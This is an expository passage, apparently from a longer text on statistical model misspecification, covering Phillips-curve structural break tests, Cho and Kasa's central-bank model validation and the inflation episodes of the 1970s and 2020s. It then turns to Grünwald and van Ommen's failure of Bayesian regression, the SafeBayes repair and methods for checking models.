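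Robert Lucas generalised the argument in 1976. People's decisions depend partly on the policy they expect, so the coefficients of an equation that summarises their behaviour will change when policy does. This argument, known as the Lucas critique, implies that a model can forecast well under one policy and still be a poor guide to the effects of another.

For example, suppose that inflation has usually died away by half each year, so people expect it to be half of last year's rate. Let $\kappa$ be 0.5. A regression of inflation on last year's inflation and unemployment will estimate both coefficients correctly. If inflation then stays constant at $\pi$, the equation becomes $0.5\pi = -0.5(u - u^*)$, which seems to imply that one point more inflation permanently lowers unemployment by one point. But to use this trade-off, a government has to stop inflation from dying away. Once people notice,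 they expect all of last year's inflation to continue, the coefficient on past inflation rises from 0.5 to 1, and unemployment goes back to $u^*$. Thomas Sargent made this point in 1971 against economists who had taken a coefficient below 1 as evidence of a permanent trade-off.

### Tests for changed coefficients

The standard tests ask whether one set of coefficients fits the whole record. For the Chow test, which dates from 1960, an economist fits the equation once to all the data, which leaves a sum of squared errors $S$, and then separately to the data before and after the suspected break, which leaves $S_1$ and $S_2$. With $k$ coefficients and $n$ observations, the test statistic is

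$$F = \frac{(S - S_1 - S_2)/k}{(S_1 + S_2)/(n - 2k)}$$

The numerator is the improvement per extra coefficient from fitting two lines, and the denominator is the remaining noise. For the annual US data with a break at the start of 1970, $S$ is 178.0, $S_1$ is 6.0 and $S_2$ is 63.0. This gives an $F$ of 12.6, far above the 5 per cent critical value of 3.6.

The date of a break is usually unknown in advance, and an economist who picks it after looking at the data will find breaks too easily. Donald Andrews solved this problem in 1993 with the sup-F test, which computes Chow's statistic for every date in the middle of the record and keeps the largest. The largest of many statistics is often large by chance, so the critical value must be higher. For two coefficients and the middle 70 per cent of a long record, it is about 5.9 instead of 3.0. Jushan Bai and Pierre Perron extended the method to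 several breaks in 1998. For each number of breaks, their procedure finds the dates that leave the smallest total squared error, and it adds a break only if a test within the existing segments supports another.

The table shows the results of the first two tests for the original curve and for a version that uses last year's inflation as a rough measure of expected inflation. This version regresses the change in inflation, rather than its level, on unemployment.

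| Left side of the equation | Slope, 1960–69 | Slope, 1970–79 | Chow F at 1970 | Largest F, and first year after the break |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflation | −1.18 | +0.33 | 12.6 | 18.1 (1974) |
| Change in inflation | −0.45 | −1.28 | 2.0 | 16.9 (1973) |

Allowing for expectations makes the slope negative in both decades and removes the evidence of a break in 1970. But the search over all dates still finds a large break, now in 1973. Food and oil prices rose steeply in 1973 and 1974, so this break may come from another missing variable. It may also reflect a real change in how inflation responds to unemployment. The statistic is weak evidence on its own, because only seven years of data follow the break and they are much noisier than the earlier data. The Chow and sup-F tests in this form assume equal noise before and after the break.

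None of these tests can separate the two explanations, because they test only whether the best-fitting coefficients stayed the same. A change in $\kappa$ moves those coefficients, and so does a change in the covariance between unemployment and an omitted variable. When the omitted variable drifts gradually, Bai and Perron's procedure approximates the drift with a series of steps, and a longer record may support more steps. The same difficulty arose with the straight line fitted to a parabola. To make progress, an economist has to measure a candidate variable, add it to the equation and see whether the coefficients become stable.

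### A central bank that keeps refitting

In *The Conquest of American Inflation* (1999), Sargent studied a central bank that never does this. Cho and Kasa (2015), in *Learning and Model Validation*, use his model as their main example. The bank dislikes inflation and unemployment equally, and tries to minimise the average of $u^2 + \pi^2$. It believes that $u = \gamma_0 + \gamma_1 \pi$, estimates the two coefficients by least squares, and chooses the target for inflation that would be best if the equation were true:

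$$x = -\frac{\gamma_0 \gamma_1}{1 + \gamma_1^2}$$

In reality only unexpected inflation affects unemployment. The public knows the target $x$, and actual inflation $\pi$ is $x$ plus a random error. Unemployment $u$ is $u^* - \theta(\pi - x)$ plus another random error. The bank's model class is misspecified because its equation leaves out $x$.

When $\theta = 1$ and the natural rate is 5 per cent, a bank that keeps its inflation target at 5 per cent will see data scattered around the line $u = 10 - \pi$. That line implies that the best target is 5 per cent, so the bank has no reason to change it. Economists call this a self-confirming equilibrium. The bank believes that zero inflation would push unemployment up to 10 per cent, but unemployment would stay at 5. Apart from random errors, the bank's loss is 50, and it would be 25 with zero inflation.

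The bank's estimates do not stay there for ever, because it gives old data less weight in case the economy has changed. If the weight on the newest observation, called the gain, is 0.01, the bank relies mostly on roughly the last hundred observations. Occasionally a run of random errors makes the trade-off look weaker than usual. The bank lowers its target a little, the public expects lower inflation, and unemployment does not rise. These observations flatten the estimated curve further, so the bank lowers the target again, and inflation falls quickly to near zero. Once the target settles there, the only variation left in inflation is unexpected, and unexpected inflation does move unemployment. The bank's estimates gradually return to the old curve, and it raises inflation back towards 5 per cent.

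Every parameter of the true economy is constant throughout this cycle. The bank's estimated coefficients keep moving because its own policy changes the data. Cho and Kasa simulated a bank that sets its target to zero whenever a significance test cannot reject a slope of zero, but this only delayed the return of inflation slightly. The bank soon rejects the zero slope because the correlation between inflation and unemployment is real, even though the bank cannot use it to lower unemployment.

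### Testing the class as well as refitting

Cho and Kasa then gave the bank a second model, in which unemployment varies randomly around a constant whatever inflation does. This is a vertical Phillips curve, and a bank that uses it always aims for zero inflation. The bank follows a procedure they call model validation:

1. It updates the coefficients of both models with every new observation, including those of the model it is not using.
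2. It tests the model in use for misspecification.
3. If the model passes, the bank bases policy on it for another period.
4. If the model fails, the bank draws a new one at random, with better odds for models that have forecast well. It may draw the rejected model again.

The test in step 2 is a Lagrange multiplier test, and refitting already produces most of what the bank needs to compute it. Each forecast error adjusts the coefficients. When a model is adequate and its coefficients have settled, these adjustments are small and roughly cancel out. The bank keeps a running average of the squared adjustments, scaled by their usual size, and rejects the model if the average passes a threshold. Averaging keeps one strange observation from causing a rejection. The threshold starts high after each switch and falls as the coefficients settle, because a newly adopted model's coefficients come from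 data the bank generated while following a different model. Like the CUSUM, the test runs continuously, so it needs a higher threshold than a single test would.

So the bank normally retunes its model, and changes the model's class only after the test rejects it. In the simulation, the bank starts with the ordinary Phillips curve and inflation at 5 per cent. When a run of errors sets off the fall in inflation, the coefficients have to move much faster than usual and the test rejects the curve. The bank switches to the vertical curve, which it goes on testing in the same way, and inflation stays at zero for the rest of the simulation.

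A bank that averages the two models by their Bayesian probabilities does worse in the same simulation. It puts some weight on the vertical curve early on but eventually puts nearly all of it on the ordinary one. The usual theorems that Bayesian learners find the truth do not apply, because the vertical curve is misspecified too, as it leaves out the effect of unexpected inflation. Cho and Kasa compare this result with a 2007 study by Cogley, Colacito and Sargent, in which an averaging bank always learns the truth. In that study, the natural-rate model correctly includes expected inflation, and the bank already knows each model's parameters. The failure therefore depends on the bank having no correct model and having to estimate the parameters, and is not a general objection to averaging.

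### Which model the bank ends up using

Model switches are rare when the gain is small. Cho and Kasa use large deviations theory, the mathematics of very unlikely runs of events, to work out how rare. For each model $i$ they calculate a number $V_i$, which measures how unlikely a run of errors has to be to drive that model's coefficients far enough for a rejection. The expected time until rejection grows roughly like $e^{V_i/\varepsilon}$, where $\varepsilon$ is the gain. If $a_i$ is the probability of drawing model $i$ after a rejection, the share of time the bank spends using it is approximately

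$$p_i = \frac{a_i\, e^{V_i/\varepsilon}}{\sum_j a_j\, e^{V_j/\varepsilon}}$$

Suppose two models have values $V_i$ of 0.05 and 0.03 and are equally likely to be drawn. At a gain of 0.01, the bank uses the first about seven times as often as the second. At a gain of 0.002, the ratio is about 22,000. As the gain shrinks, the bank uses the model with the largest $V_i$ almost all the time, and the rule for drawing a replacement stops mattering as long as every model has some chance of being drawn.

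At a gain of 0.01, the formula gives a rejection about every 105 periods for the ordinary Phillips curve and about every 300,000 for the vertical curve. If a period is a month, those intervals are about 9 years and 25,000 years. Rejections of the ordinary curve came less often in the simulations than the formula implies, and Cho and Kasa caution that a gain of 0.01 may be too large for the approximation. But the gap between the two models is so wide that this hardly affects the conclusion.

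A model lasts when its estimates are precise, and so less likely to drift, and when feedback from the bank's beliefs to the data is weak. With strong feedback, wrong coefficients change the economy in a way that makes them look nearly right, so the data do little to correct them. The ordinary Phillips curve has strong feedback because the bank's estimate determines the target, which determines where the data fall, while the vertical curve has no feedback.

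Neither property requires the model to be true. Cho and Kasa show this with a bank that chooses between two ordinary Phillips curves, one regressing unemployment on inflation and the other regressing inflation on unemployment. The second is further from the truth, because it treats unemployment as unrelated to the errors in the equation. It also gives a flatter curve, so reducing inflation appears to raise unemployment more. With Sargent's parameters, it supports inflation of 10 per cent instead of 5, with the same average unemployment. But unemployment varies twice as much as inflation, so the bank estimates the second curve's slope more precisely, and the worse model passes the test for longer. Cho and Kasa suggest, without proving it, that adding the vertical curve to the list of models would again lead the bank to low inflation.

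Bullard (2006), in *Discussion of In-Koo Cho and Kenneth Kasa, "Learning and Model Validation"*, called the winning model in an early version of their paper the "least falsifiable" of those available. He also pointed out that a bank using this rule may not know that a better model exists until the current one fails, which is a drawback of waiting for a rejection. A bank could reduce this problem by judging models on the inflation and unemployment they produce, but the staff who build a model often do not know exactly what policymakers want.

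### When expecting drift causes drift

The obvious protection against changing coefficients is a model that lets them change. A forecaster might average such a model with a constant one, weighting each by how well it predicts. On the Nile this would do little harm, because if the average flow were constant, the constant model would predict slightly better and gain weight. *Gresham's Law of Model Averaging* (Cho and Kasa, 2016; final version in the *American Economic Review*, 2017) shows that this averaging can fail when forecasts affect the data.

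The example is the price of an asset, not inflation. The price depends on dividends and on the price people expect next period. All the true parameters are constant. One forecaster assumes a constant relation between dividends and price, and another assumes it drifts randomly. A policymaker averages their forecasts, weighting each by its model's Bayesian probability, but does not account for the effect of this average on the price.

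That effect is large. In the paper's calibration, the price rises by 1.0 for each unit of dividends if everybody forecasts correctly. If forecasters assume 1.1 instead, the price actually rises by 1.095. A forecaster who expects the relation to move revises the estimate after every surprise, and each revision makes the relation move. Once the drifting model has more than about 53 per cent of the weight, the relation moves enough for that model to predict better on average than the constant one. Below that share, the constant model predicts better. The weights therefore tend towards one extreme or the other.

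If the assumed drift is small, weight moves from the constant model to the drifting model much more easily than it moves back. When the constant model has nearly all the weight, a run of shocks occasionally pushes its estimate away from the correct value. The drifting model adjusts faster, predicts better for a while and gains weight, and the prices then become volatile enough to keep it ahead. Cho and Kasa prove that, as the assumed drift becomes small, the share of time in which the drifting model has almost all the weight approaches 100 per cent in very long runs. In their *Model averaging and persistent disagreement*, a policymaker with complete faith in the stationary model reaches the correct equilibrium, but "even a grain of doubt" is enough to prevent it.

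Over realistic periods the outcome is less certain, and the drifting model wins more often when it adds less to price volatility. This comes from 10,000 simulations of 2,000 periods, starting from equal weights. With a very small assumed drift, the drifting model won more than 80 per cent of the time, and prices were only 13 per cent more volatile than under the constant model. With a drift fifty times larger, it won about 60 per cent of the time, and prices were 93 per cent more volatile.

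Estimating the amount of drift directly does not solve the problem. In a simplified version of the model, if everyone else revises their estimates quickly, the economy is volatile enough that each forecaster does best by revising quickly too. Model validation works better than averaging. Because the policymaker uses one model at a time, the drifting model cannot affect policy while the constant model is passing its tests. As the assumed drift goes to zero, the policymaker uses each model half the time, and for larger drift the policymaker mostly uses the constant model.

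### Wrong models that survive any competitor

A learner can also decide when to switch by comparing the current model directly with rivals instead of testing it against a fixed standard. Ba (2021) studies this approach in *Robust Model Misspecification and Paradigm Shifts*, a University of Pennsylvania working paper. The learner updates beliefs about the parameters by Bayes' rule, acts on the current model, and switches when the observed outcomes are more probable under a rival by some factor greater than 1. Ba asks which wrong models have a positive chance of lasting forever, given a suitable starting belief.

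A model can survive against every possible finite set of rivals, including the truth, only if it has a self-confirming equilibrium that a learner using only that model could reach and stay in. In such an equilibrium, the model exactly predicts the outcomes of the choices the learner makes, though it can be wrong about choices the learner never makes. Ba also finds that restricting the rivals to models with similar predictions does not help a wrong model, because mixing a little of the true model into it always produces a close rival that fits better. A wrong model can survive more easily if the rivals must also have the same form, such as other straight lines.

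In Ba's examples, an overconfident worker who blames a colleague for poor results can keep that belief whatever other model they consider, because assuming a worse colleague explains the results perfectly. An investor who underestimates risk will switch to a competing model that predicts the volatility correctly, but can keep the wrong model if the only aim is to match average returns. A monopolist with mistaken beliefs about demand will give them up even when the only alternatives are other straight-line demand curves, because a slightly different line always fits better.

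Sargent's bank at 5 per cent inflation is in a similar position to the worker. As long as the target stays fixed, $u = 10 - \pi$ gives exactly the right distribution of unemployment at each level of inflation. Even a rival model that matched the true economy could not achieve a better average log score on those data, so the class-level ratio would not tend to grow. The bank can discover the missing variable only by changing its target, and under its model it has no reason to do that. In Sargent's version, it changes the target by accident, because it discounts old data and its estimates drift.

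### What the delay cost in the 1970s

Giorgio Primiceri estimated in 2006 how far policymakers' mistaken beliefs could account for US inflation. In his model, they learn about the economy in real time and choose the best policy given what they believe. Inflation can rise for years if they underestimate both the natural rate of unemployment, which leads them to stimulate the economy too much, and the persistence of inflation, which leads them to expect it to fall by itself. Primiceri found that the model was a good explanation for the rise of inflation in the 1960s and 1970s and its sharp fall in the early 1980s.

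On this account, policymakers mainly had wrong parameter values, which better data could have corrected. Cho and Kasa cite a 2002 study that supports this reading, in which Christina and David Romer argued that by the early 1970s the Federal Reserve already accepted that there was a natural rate but underestimated it. If so, the Federal Reserve had changed its model class before the worst inflation, and the later damage came from poorly tuned parameters in the new class.

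Christopher Sims and Tao Zha disputed how much policy had changed. In a 2006 paper they fitted models of the US economy in which the coefficients, the sizes of the random shocks, or both could switch between regimes. In the best-fitting model, only the sizes of the shocks changed. Among the models that also let coefficients change, the best was one in which only the coefficients of the monetary policy rule did, and the differences were too small to explain the rise and fall of inflation. The annual data above also show larger shocks, with the typical error in the equation for the change in inflation growing from about 0.5 points in the 1960s to 2.3 in the 1970s.

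Larger shocks make changes in coefficients harder to detect, so the coefficients may have changed even if the best-fitting model keeps them constant. Primiceri's explanation also has some support because it is consistent with what policymakers believed, which Sims and Zha did not model. But their result makes it risky to blame all of the inflation on a wrong Phillips curve, since some of it would probably have happened even if the central bank had used the right one.

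### Did the curve bend after 2021?

By the 2010s the US Phillips curve looked almost flat. Hazell, Herreño, Nakamura and Steinsson argued in 2022 that most of the apparent flattening came from expectations. They compared inflation and unemployment across US states. States share a national monetary policy and so have roughly the same long-run expected inflation, which means that comparing them removes that variable without the need to measure it. They found that the slope was small and had been small even in the early 1980s.

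Then inflation rose sharply. Consumer prices increased by 1.8 per cent in 2019, 8.0 per cent in 2022 and 4.1 per cent in 2023, while unemployment averaged 3.6 or 3.7 per cent in all three years. This is evidence against every curve, straight or bent, that uses unemployment alone, because any such curve predicts nearly the same inflation for all three years. Retuning the slope would not fix this, so the equation needs at least one other variable.

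Pierpaolo Benigno and Gauti Eggertsson proposed in 2023 that the missing variable was job vacancies per unemployed person. In their account, inflation responds weakly to this ratio when it is below one and strongly when it is above one, because firms that cannot find workers have to raise wages. The ratio reached about 2 in early 2022. On this view, the curve had always been nonlinear, and economists had missed the bend because vacancies had seldom exceeded the number of unemployed people. One difficulty is that the ratio was already around 1.2 in 2018 and 2019, yet inflation stayed near 2 per cent.

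Ben Bernanke and Olivier Blanchard gave more weight to supply, concluding in 2023 that higher energy and food prices and shortages of particular goods had caused most of the initial surge in inflation. They found that the tight labour market had contributed little at first but would have more lasting effects. In 2025 Paul Beaudry, Chenyu Hou and Franck Portier argued that the evidence for a bend in the curve was fragile and depended on how the equation measured expectations and supply shocks. If they are right, the relationship is linear and only appears to bend because the equation omits variables that rise with labour market tightness.

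The later loosening of the labour market offers a partial test. Vacancies per unemployed person fell from about 2 in March 2022 to about 1.2 in June 2024, and annual inflation fell from 8.5 to 3.0 per cent. If the surge had come from a lasting increase in the slope of a straight line, the further fall in the ratio to about 1.0 by July 2025 should have brought inflation down to around 1.6 per cent, but it was 2.7 per cent. A curve that flattens near a ratio of one would fit this better, but so would a flat curve combined with supply shocks that had mostly faded by 2024. New US tariffs were also raising prices in 2025 and may have offset some of the fall that the steeper line predicts.

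## A Bayesian regression that settles on the wrong models

The central bank that averaged its models by Bayes' rule went wrong partly because its own policy changed the economy. Grünwald and van Ommen (2017), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, show that Bayesian averaging can fail without this feedback. In their simulation, the process that generates the data never changes. The model class includes the correct average response to every input and is wrong only in what it assumes about the noise.

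A Bayesian learner starts with a prior, which gives each model in the class a weight. After every observation, the learner multiplies each weight by the probability that the model gave to the outcome, then rescales the weights so that they sum to one. The new weights are the posterior, and the learner's forecast is the average of the models' forecasts under those weights.

### Half the points have no noise

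The class contains linear regressions with an intercept and 0 to 50 input variables, added in a fixed order. Under each model, the noise is normally distributed with the same variance at every input. In the simulation, a fair coin toss determines how each observation is generated. On heads, the inputs and the outcome are all exactly zero. On tails, the inputs are independent draws from a standard normal distribution, and the outcome is 0.1 times the sum of the first four inputs, plus noise with variance 1/20.

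The noise variance averages 1/40 over both kinds of points. The best-fitting parameters are therefore the true coefficients and a variance of 1/40, and forecasts made with them have an expected squared error of 0.025. The points at zero look harmless because they lie exactly on the true line.

The priors are conventional. A model with $p$ variables gets a weight proportional to $1/\big((p+2)\,(\log(p+2))^2\big)$, so the correct four-variable model starts with about 42 times the weight of the 50-variable one. The coefficients have normal priors centred on zero. The prior on the variance has its scale set to the true value of 1/40, according to a longer 2014 version of the paper. Grünwald and van Ommen also tried equal weights for every number of variables and got indistinguishable results.

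As the data accumulate, most of the posterior weight moves to models with more and more variables. For about the first 100 observations, the learner's squared error, averaged over time, is roughly 0.075, about three times the best possible. Always predicting zero would have given a lower error, 0.045. The learner is also overconfident, because its posterior implies a smaller squared error than it actually makes. After about 100 observations, it recovers slowly.

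The same learner did excellently on comparison data simulated with noise of variance 1/40 at every point. Allowing 100 variables instead of 50 made almost no difference there, but it delayed the recovery considerably in the data with the points at zero. Grünwald and van Ommen infer that the learner would never recover with an unlimited list of variables, though they have not proved it.

### How averaging imitates unequal noise

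A regression with many variables can pass close to most of the noisy points, so its noise variance can be small. A smaller variance raises the log score at every point at zero, where the prediction is already right. Halving the standard deviation adds $\log 2$, or about 0.69, at each of these points. With 50 variables and about 50 noisy points among the first 100, this overfitting remains possible until roughly the sample size at which the recovery begins.

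Each of these overfitted regressions predicts new data badly, but their average has a good log score. Their predictions agree when all the inputs are zero and differ elsewhere, so the averaged forecast is narrow at zero and wide at other inputs. Averaging over the posterior therefore imitates the true noise, which also varies with the inputs in this way, even though no single regression has this feature.

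For a single member with noise variance $\sigma^2$ and expected squared error $R$, the expected log score is

$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\log(2\pi\sigma^2) - \frac{R}{2\sigma^2}$$

A member with a nearly optimal log score must therefore have a nearly optimal squared error too. The formula does not apply to an average of members, so the averaged forecast can have a better log score than the best-fitting member and still have three times its squared error. Grünwald and van Ommen call this bad misspecification, though it is not a problem for a user who cares only about the log score. Bad misspecification can arise only if averaging members produces distributions outside the class. Adding every possible average to the class would prevent it, but for regression that would mean allowing noise distributions with arbitrarily many peaks, which is impractical.

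### Certainty about the better of two wrong coins

Posterior weights sum to one even when every model in the class predicts badly. Suppose a class contains two coins, one that lands heads 80 per cent of the time and one that lands heads 20 per cent of the time, and the real coin is fair. Each head multiplies the odds on the first coin by four, and each tail divides them by four. After 55 heads and 45 tails, the odds on the first coin are $4^{10}$, or about a million to one, so almost all the posterior weight is on one of two equally wrong models. A fair coin gives a split at least this uneven, in either direction, in about 37 per cent of runs of 100 tosses.

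The same limit applies to the learner's forecasts. The product of the probabilities the learner gave to the outcomes is a weighted average of the members' own products, so it can never exceed the product for the best member in hindsight. If the learner used its own Bayesian forecast as the rival in the class-level evidence ratio, the ratio could never rise above 1. So evidence against the class has to come from a rival that can do something that the class cannot.

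Robert Berk proved in 1966 that, under regularity conditions, the posterior in a misspecified class concentrates on the best-fitting parameter, or on the set of best-fitting parameters if several tie. Bas Kleijn and Aad van der Vaart showed in 2012 that, for a fixed and finite number of parameters, the posterior becomes approximately normal around the maximum-likelihood estimate, but generally with the wrong width. In this simulation, a learner with few variables and much data would give a slope a posterior variance of $1/(20n)$ after $n$ observations. The estimate's actual variance is $1/(10n)$, because only half the points carry information about the slope and those points are noisier than the class assumes. An interval that should contain the best-fitting slope 95 per cent of the time would therefore contain it only 83 per cent of the time.

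These theorems are consistent with the simulation, since the learner does recover when the number of variables is finite. They don't guarantee how soon it recovers. Grünwald and van Ommen note that for infinite classes, the known theorems need much stronger conditions when the class is wrong than when it is correct, and that their regression violates one of the weakest known sets of conditions.

### White's information-matrix test

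Halbert White's test of 1982 compares two estimates of how much an observation reveals about a parameter. One is the curvature of the log-likelihood, and the other is the average square of its gradient. If the class contains the truth, they agree on average at the true parameter:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[-\frac{\partial^2 \log p_\theta}{\partial\theta^2}\right] = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(\frac{\partial \log p_\theta}{\partial\theta}\right)^2\right]$$

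At the best-fitting parameters, the curvature for a slope in the simulation is 20 and the squared gradient is 40. This factor of two also makes the posterior too narrow. With several parameters, the curvature and the squared gradient each become a matrix, and the test checks whether the differences between their entries are larger than chance would produce.

Maximum likelihood sets the average gradient to zero on the original data whether or not the model class is right, so the average is informative only on new data. In *Bootstrapped Control Limits for Score-Based Concept Drift Control Charts*, Wu and Apley (2026) monitor it to detect changes in the relation between inputs and outcome, and argue that this usually works even when the class is misspecified. Like the Chow test, such a chart cannot distinguish a parameter shift from a structural one.

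White's test is hard to use on large models. The 50-variable regression has 52 parameters, which gives 1,378 distinct entries to compare using 100 observations, so an analyst would have to select a few. With its standard critical values, the test also rejects correct models far too often in moderate samples. Joel Horowitz showed in 1994 that simulating new data from the fitted model gives much better critical values. The test cannot detect some errors, however large the sample. For a Poisson model of counts, it only checks whether the variance equals the mean, so any other distribution with that property passes.

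### Predictive checks and held-out data

In a posterior predictive check, the analyst chooses a feature of the data that matters to them, then repeatedly draws parameters from the posterior, simulates a data set of the original size, and computes the feature. The p-value is the share of simulated data sets in which the feature is at least as extreme as in the real one. In Grünwald and van Ommen's simulation, a natural feature is the number of outcomes equal to exactly zero. About half the outcomes in the real data are zero, and none are in data simulated with normal noise, so the check would immediately show that the model class is wrong. A check on the average outcome would probably find nothing wrong.

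The usual objection is that these checks use the data twice, once to fit the posterior and again to test it. If the class is normal distributions with known variance and unknown mean, the prior is flat, and the feature is the sample mean, then the posterior and the simulated means both centre on the observed mean. The p-value is therefore always 0.5, and the check never rejects. Other features usually give less extreme results, but a nominal 5 per cent check typically rejects a correct model less than 5 per cent of the time, and it also loses power against wrong models.

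Holding out data solves this problem. If the analyst fits the normal mean on half the sample and predicts the mean of the other half, a check at the 5 per cent level rejects a correct model exactly 5 per cent of the time. Gemma Moran, David Blei and Rajesh Ranganath have developed such checks for general Bayesian models. Splitting the data makes the fit less precise and the test sample smaller, and the result can depend on the split.

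Gelman defended the original version in 2013. He argued that a p-value of 0.5 for the sample mean is right because the fitted model reproduces that mean, and the analyst learns that this aspect of the fit is adequate. That is reasonable for someone exploring where a model fails. Held-out checks are better suited to an automated learner deciding when to change its model class, because it needs a known false-alarm rate.

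### Scoring each forecast before the outcome

Philip Dawid proposed in 1984 that statisticians judge a model by its sequence of forecasts, each made using only earlier observations. Every observation is then held-out data before it is used to fit the model. Standard Bayesian model comparison already works this way, because the log of the probability a model assigns to the whole record is the sum of its one-step log scores. With equal prior weights, the model with the highest posterior probability is the one that has forecast best so far.

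Such a comparison only ranks the available models. To judge a single model, Françoise Seillier-Moiseiwitsch and Dawid took the difference between its total score and the total expected under its own forecasts, then divided by the standard deviation expected under those forecasts. If the forecasts are right, the result is approximately standard normal over a long record. A learner who checks the result after every observation needs an anytime-valid version of this test.

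In the simulation run that Grünwald and van Ommen show, the averaged forecast leads the best-fitting member by more than 30 units of log score by about observation 90. This lead is a warning, because if a member drawn from the prior had generated the data, the averaged forecast would have less than one chance in $e^{30}$, or about 10 trillion, of beating that member by so much. An analyst with real data does not know which member fits best and so cannot make this comparison directly.

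### Add the rival to the prior, or check from outside

Andrew Gelman and Cosma Shalizi argued in 2013 that model checking lies outside Bayesian updating. In their view, a prior describes the assumptions of one model, and a statistician uses the posterior to work out what those assumptions imply, looks for conflicts with the data, and builds a new model when the conflicts matter. Bayesian updating cannot replace these steps, because it only redistributes probability among models already written down.

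The opposing view is that a learner who takes a rival model seriously should give it some prior weight and update by Bayes' rule. Choosing a feature to check already requires some idea of what might be wrong, and if that idea is precise enough to produce forecasts, it can go in the prior. Bayes' rule then balances the rival's better fit against its lower starting weight. A check that only rejects a model leaves the analyst without a replacement.

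In the simulation, a rival model whose noise depends on the inputs would quickly dominate the posterior and remove the problem. But a learner who suspects that the class is too small, without knowing what it lacks, might well add more input variables, which makes the failure last longer. One compromise is to include a catch-all predictor like Li and colleagues' in the prior. It can gain weight when the class fails, even if nobody has named the missing structure, but it needs enough data to forecast well, and its success does not identify what was missing. An outside check therefore seems most useful for finding how to enlarge the class, and Bayesian comparison for deciding between the old class and a specific replacement.

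### Learning more slowly

Grünwald and van Ommen's repair keeps the class and gives the data less influence. It raises each likelihood to a power $\eta$, the learning rate:

$$\pi_\eta(\theta \mid \text{data}) \propto \pi(\theta) \prod_{i} p_\theta(y_i \mid x_i)^{\eta}$$

At $\eta = 1$ this is ordinary updating, and at $\eta = 0$ the prior never changes. At $\eta = 0.5$, 100 observations have about the influence of 50. The smaller rate stops the learner from shifting weight to overfitted models before it has enough data to show that they predict badly. If the rate is below a critical value, the weights match those from ordinary updating in an altered class that does contain the true distribution, so the usual convergence theorems apply. Convergence takes about $1/\eta$ times as long.

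Their SafeBayes method chooses the rate from the data:

1. It tries 25 rates, from 1 down to 1/256.
2. For each rate, it goes through the observations in order and computes the posterior from the earlier ones.
3. It records the log score that a single member drawn from that posterior would get on average for the next observation.
4. It picks the rate with the highest total.

Step 3 scores single members, whereas ordinary Bayesian scoring uses their averaged forecast. With the two coins at even odds, the averaged forecast is 50 per cent heads and scores −1 in base-2 logarithms. A coin drawn at random scores −0.32 if it favoured the outcome and −2.32 if it did not, which averages −1.32. The learner therefore gains 0.32 by mixing members that disagree. Scoring single members removes this gain, so the method favours rates at which the posterior settles on members that are good individually. Choosing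 the rate by the ordinary Bayesian score fails because that score rewards mixing and leaves the rate near 1.

SafeBayes works well in the simulation. To reach the same error, it needs about twice as many observations as it does with equal noise, as expected when half the points carry almost no information. In the main experiment, it does slightly worse than ordinary Bayes when the model class is correct. Standard model-selection criteria (AIC, BIC and several forms of cross-validation) all had severe problems with the same data. In her 2016 master's thesis, Rianne de Heide found that SafeBayes also clearly outperformed ordinary Bayes on daily maximum temperatures at Seattle airport and on London air pollution, so the failure of ordinary Bayes is not limited to artificial data.

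### What a low rate signals

A rate far below 1 indicates that the ordinary posterior has stayed spread over members that disagree about the next outcome. For simplified classes, Grünwald and van Ommen prove that a learner who trusts the class and the prior should expect the total gap between averaged and single-member scores to grow very slowly. With the fair coin, the gap should grow roughly with the square root of the number of tosses, because the two wrong coins keep alternating as the better fit. A large total gap is therefore evidence against the class or the prior, and an analyst can compute it without knowing the true distribution.

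SafeBayes can also choose a low rate when the model class is right. In a version of the experiment that always used all 50 variables, it usually chose rates of 1/2 or 1/4 even when both the class and the prior were right. It also chose low rates when the class was right but the prior implied much larger coefficients than the true ones, and this improved its predictions. A moderately low rate is therefore a reason to run other checks, but does not by itself justify changing the class.

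Later researchers have questioned how much the repair achieves. Pei-Shien Wu and Ryan Martin compared several ways of choosing the rate and found that a method designed to calibrate the posterior's intervals tended to give more accurate coverage than the others, including SafeBayes. In some of their examples, the misspecification was too severe for any rate to fix. Yann McLatchie and colleagues showed in 2024 that, in moderate to large samples, changing the rate hardly affects predictions once the posterior has concentrated. Their result is compatible with the simulation, where the trouble occurs while there are nearly as many variables as informative points, but it suggests that changing the rate helps largely in such cases.

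A single rate also cannot correct every parameter. In the simulation, a rate of 1/2 would give the slopes intervals of the right width in large samples, but it would make the intercept's intervals too wide. Those are already right at a rate of 1, because the points at zero do carry information about the intercept. Grünwald and van Ommen acknowledge in the supplementary material to their 2017 paper that SafeBayes cannot handle some problems of misspecification. Even when SafeBayes finds the best-fitting member, that member has a noise variance of 1/40 everywhere, which is wrong at every point in the data, and only revising the model class would correct it.

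### Limits on testing a class

Some classes are so broad that the simplest form of the betting argument behind the class-level test fails. The class of all coins, with every possible bias, includes some that almost always land heads and others that almost always land tails. A fair bet must not profit on average against any coin in the class, so it cannot pay more than its stake on either outcome, and the gambler's wealth can never grow. Ramdas and colleagues describe the same obstacle in testing whether the order of observations matters.

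They give two ways round it. The gambler can discard part of the information before betting, or can play a separate game against each part of the class and count only the worst result. The class-level ratio takes the second approach by dividing by the best member in hindsight. If heads and tails alternate, no bias can explain the sequence, and a rival that gives a 90 per cent probability to a change of side multiplies the ratio by about 1.8 at each toss.

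Other limits apply to any test. Raghu Bahadur and Leonard Savage proved in 1956 that no useful test of an average exists unless the distribution is restricted in some way, such as by known bounds, because a very rare, very large value could change the average without appearing in the sample. Arnold Janssen showed in 2000 that a goodness-of-fit test can have high power against only a limited range of alternatives and does little better than chance against the rest. An analyst looking for a particular kind of missing structure therefore has to choose a test with power against it.

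### Which part of the model is wrong

In physics, an analysis usually combines several models, so a failed test doesn't show which one to change. Cruz-Martinez and colleagues describe a chain that starts with a physical theory, followed by a model of the instrument, numerical approximations of both, and often a machine-learning model. They distinguish structural errors in the theory, numerical errors in the approximations, distributional errors such as wrong assumptions about noise, and observational errors in how the instrument or its selection of data is modeled. The error in Grünwald and van Ommen's simulation is purely distributional, but it leads the regression to include too many input variables, and an analyst could easily mistake the extra variables for a structural discovery.

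Machine learning makes some of these errors easier to detect but harder to explain. It can find discrepancies across many variables at once that no plot of one or two would reveal. But a network trained on simulated data inherits the simulation's errors, and it may rely on correlations that fail outside the training range. Checks against an unrepresentative sample can miss these problems. For instance, astronomers often estimate distances to galaxies from their colours and calibrate the estimates on a smaller set with precisely measured distances. If that set contains too many bright, nearby galaxies, the calibration can look good but still be biased for the full survey.

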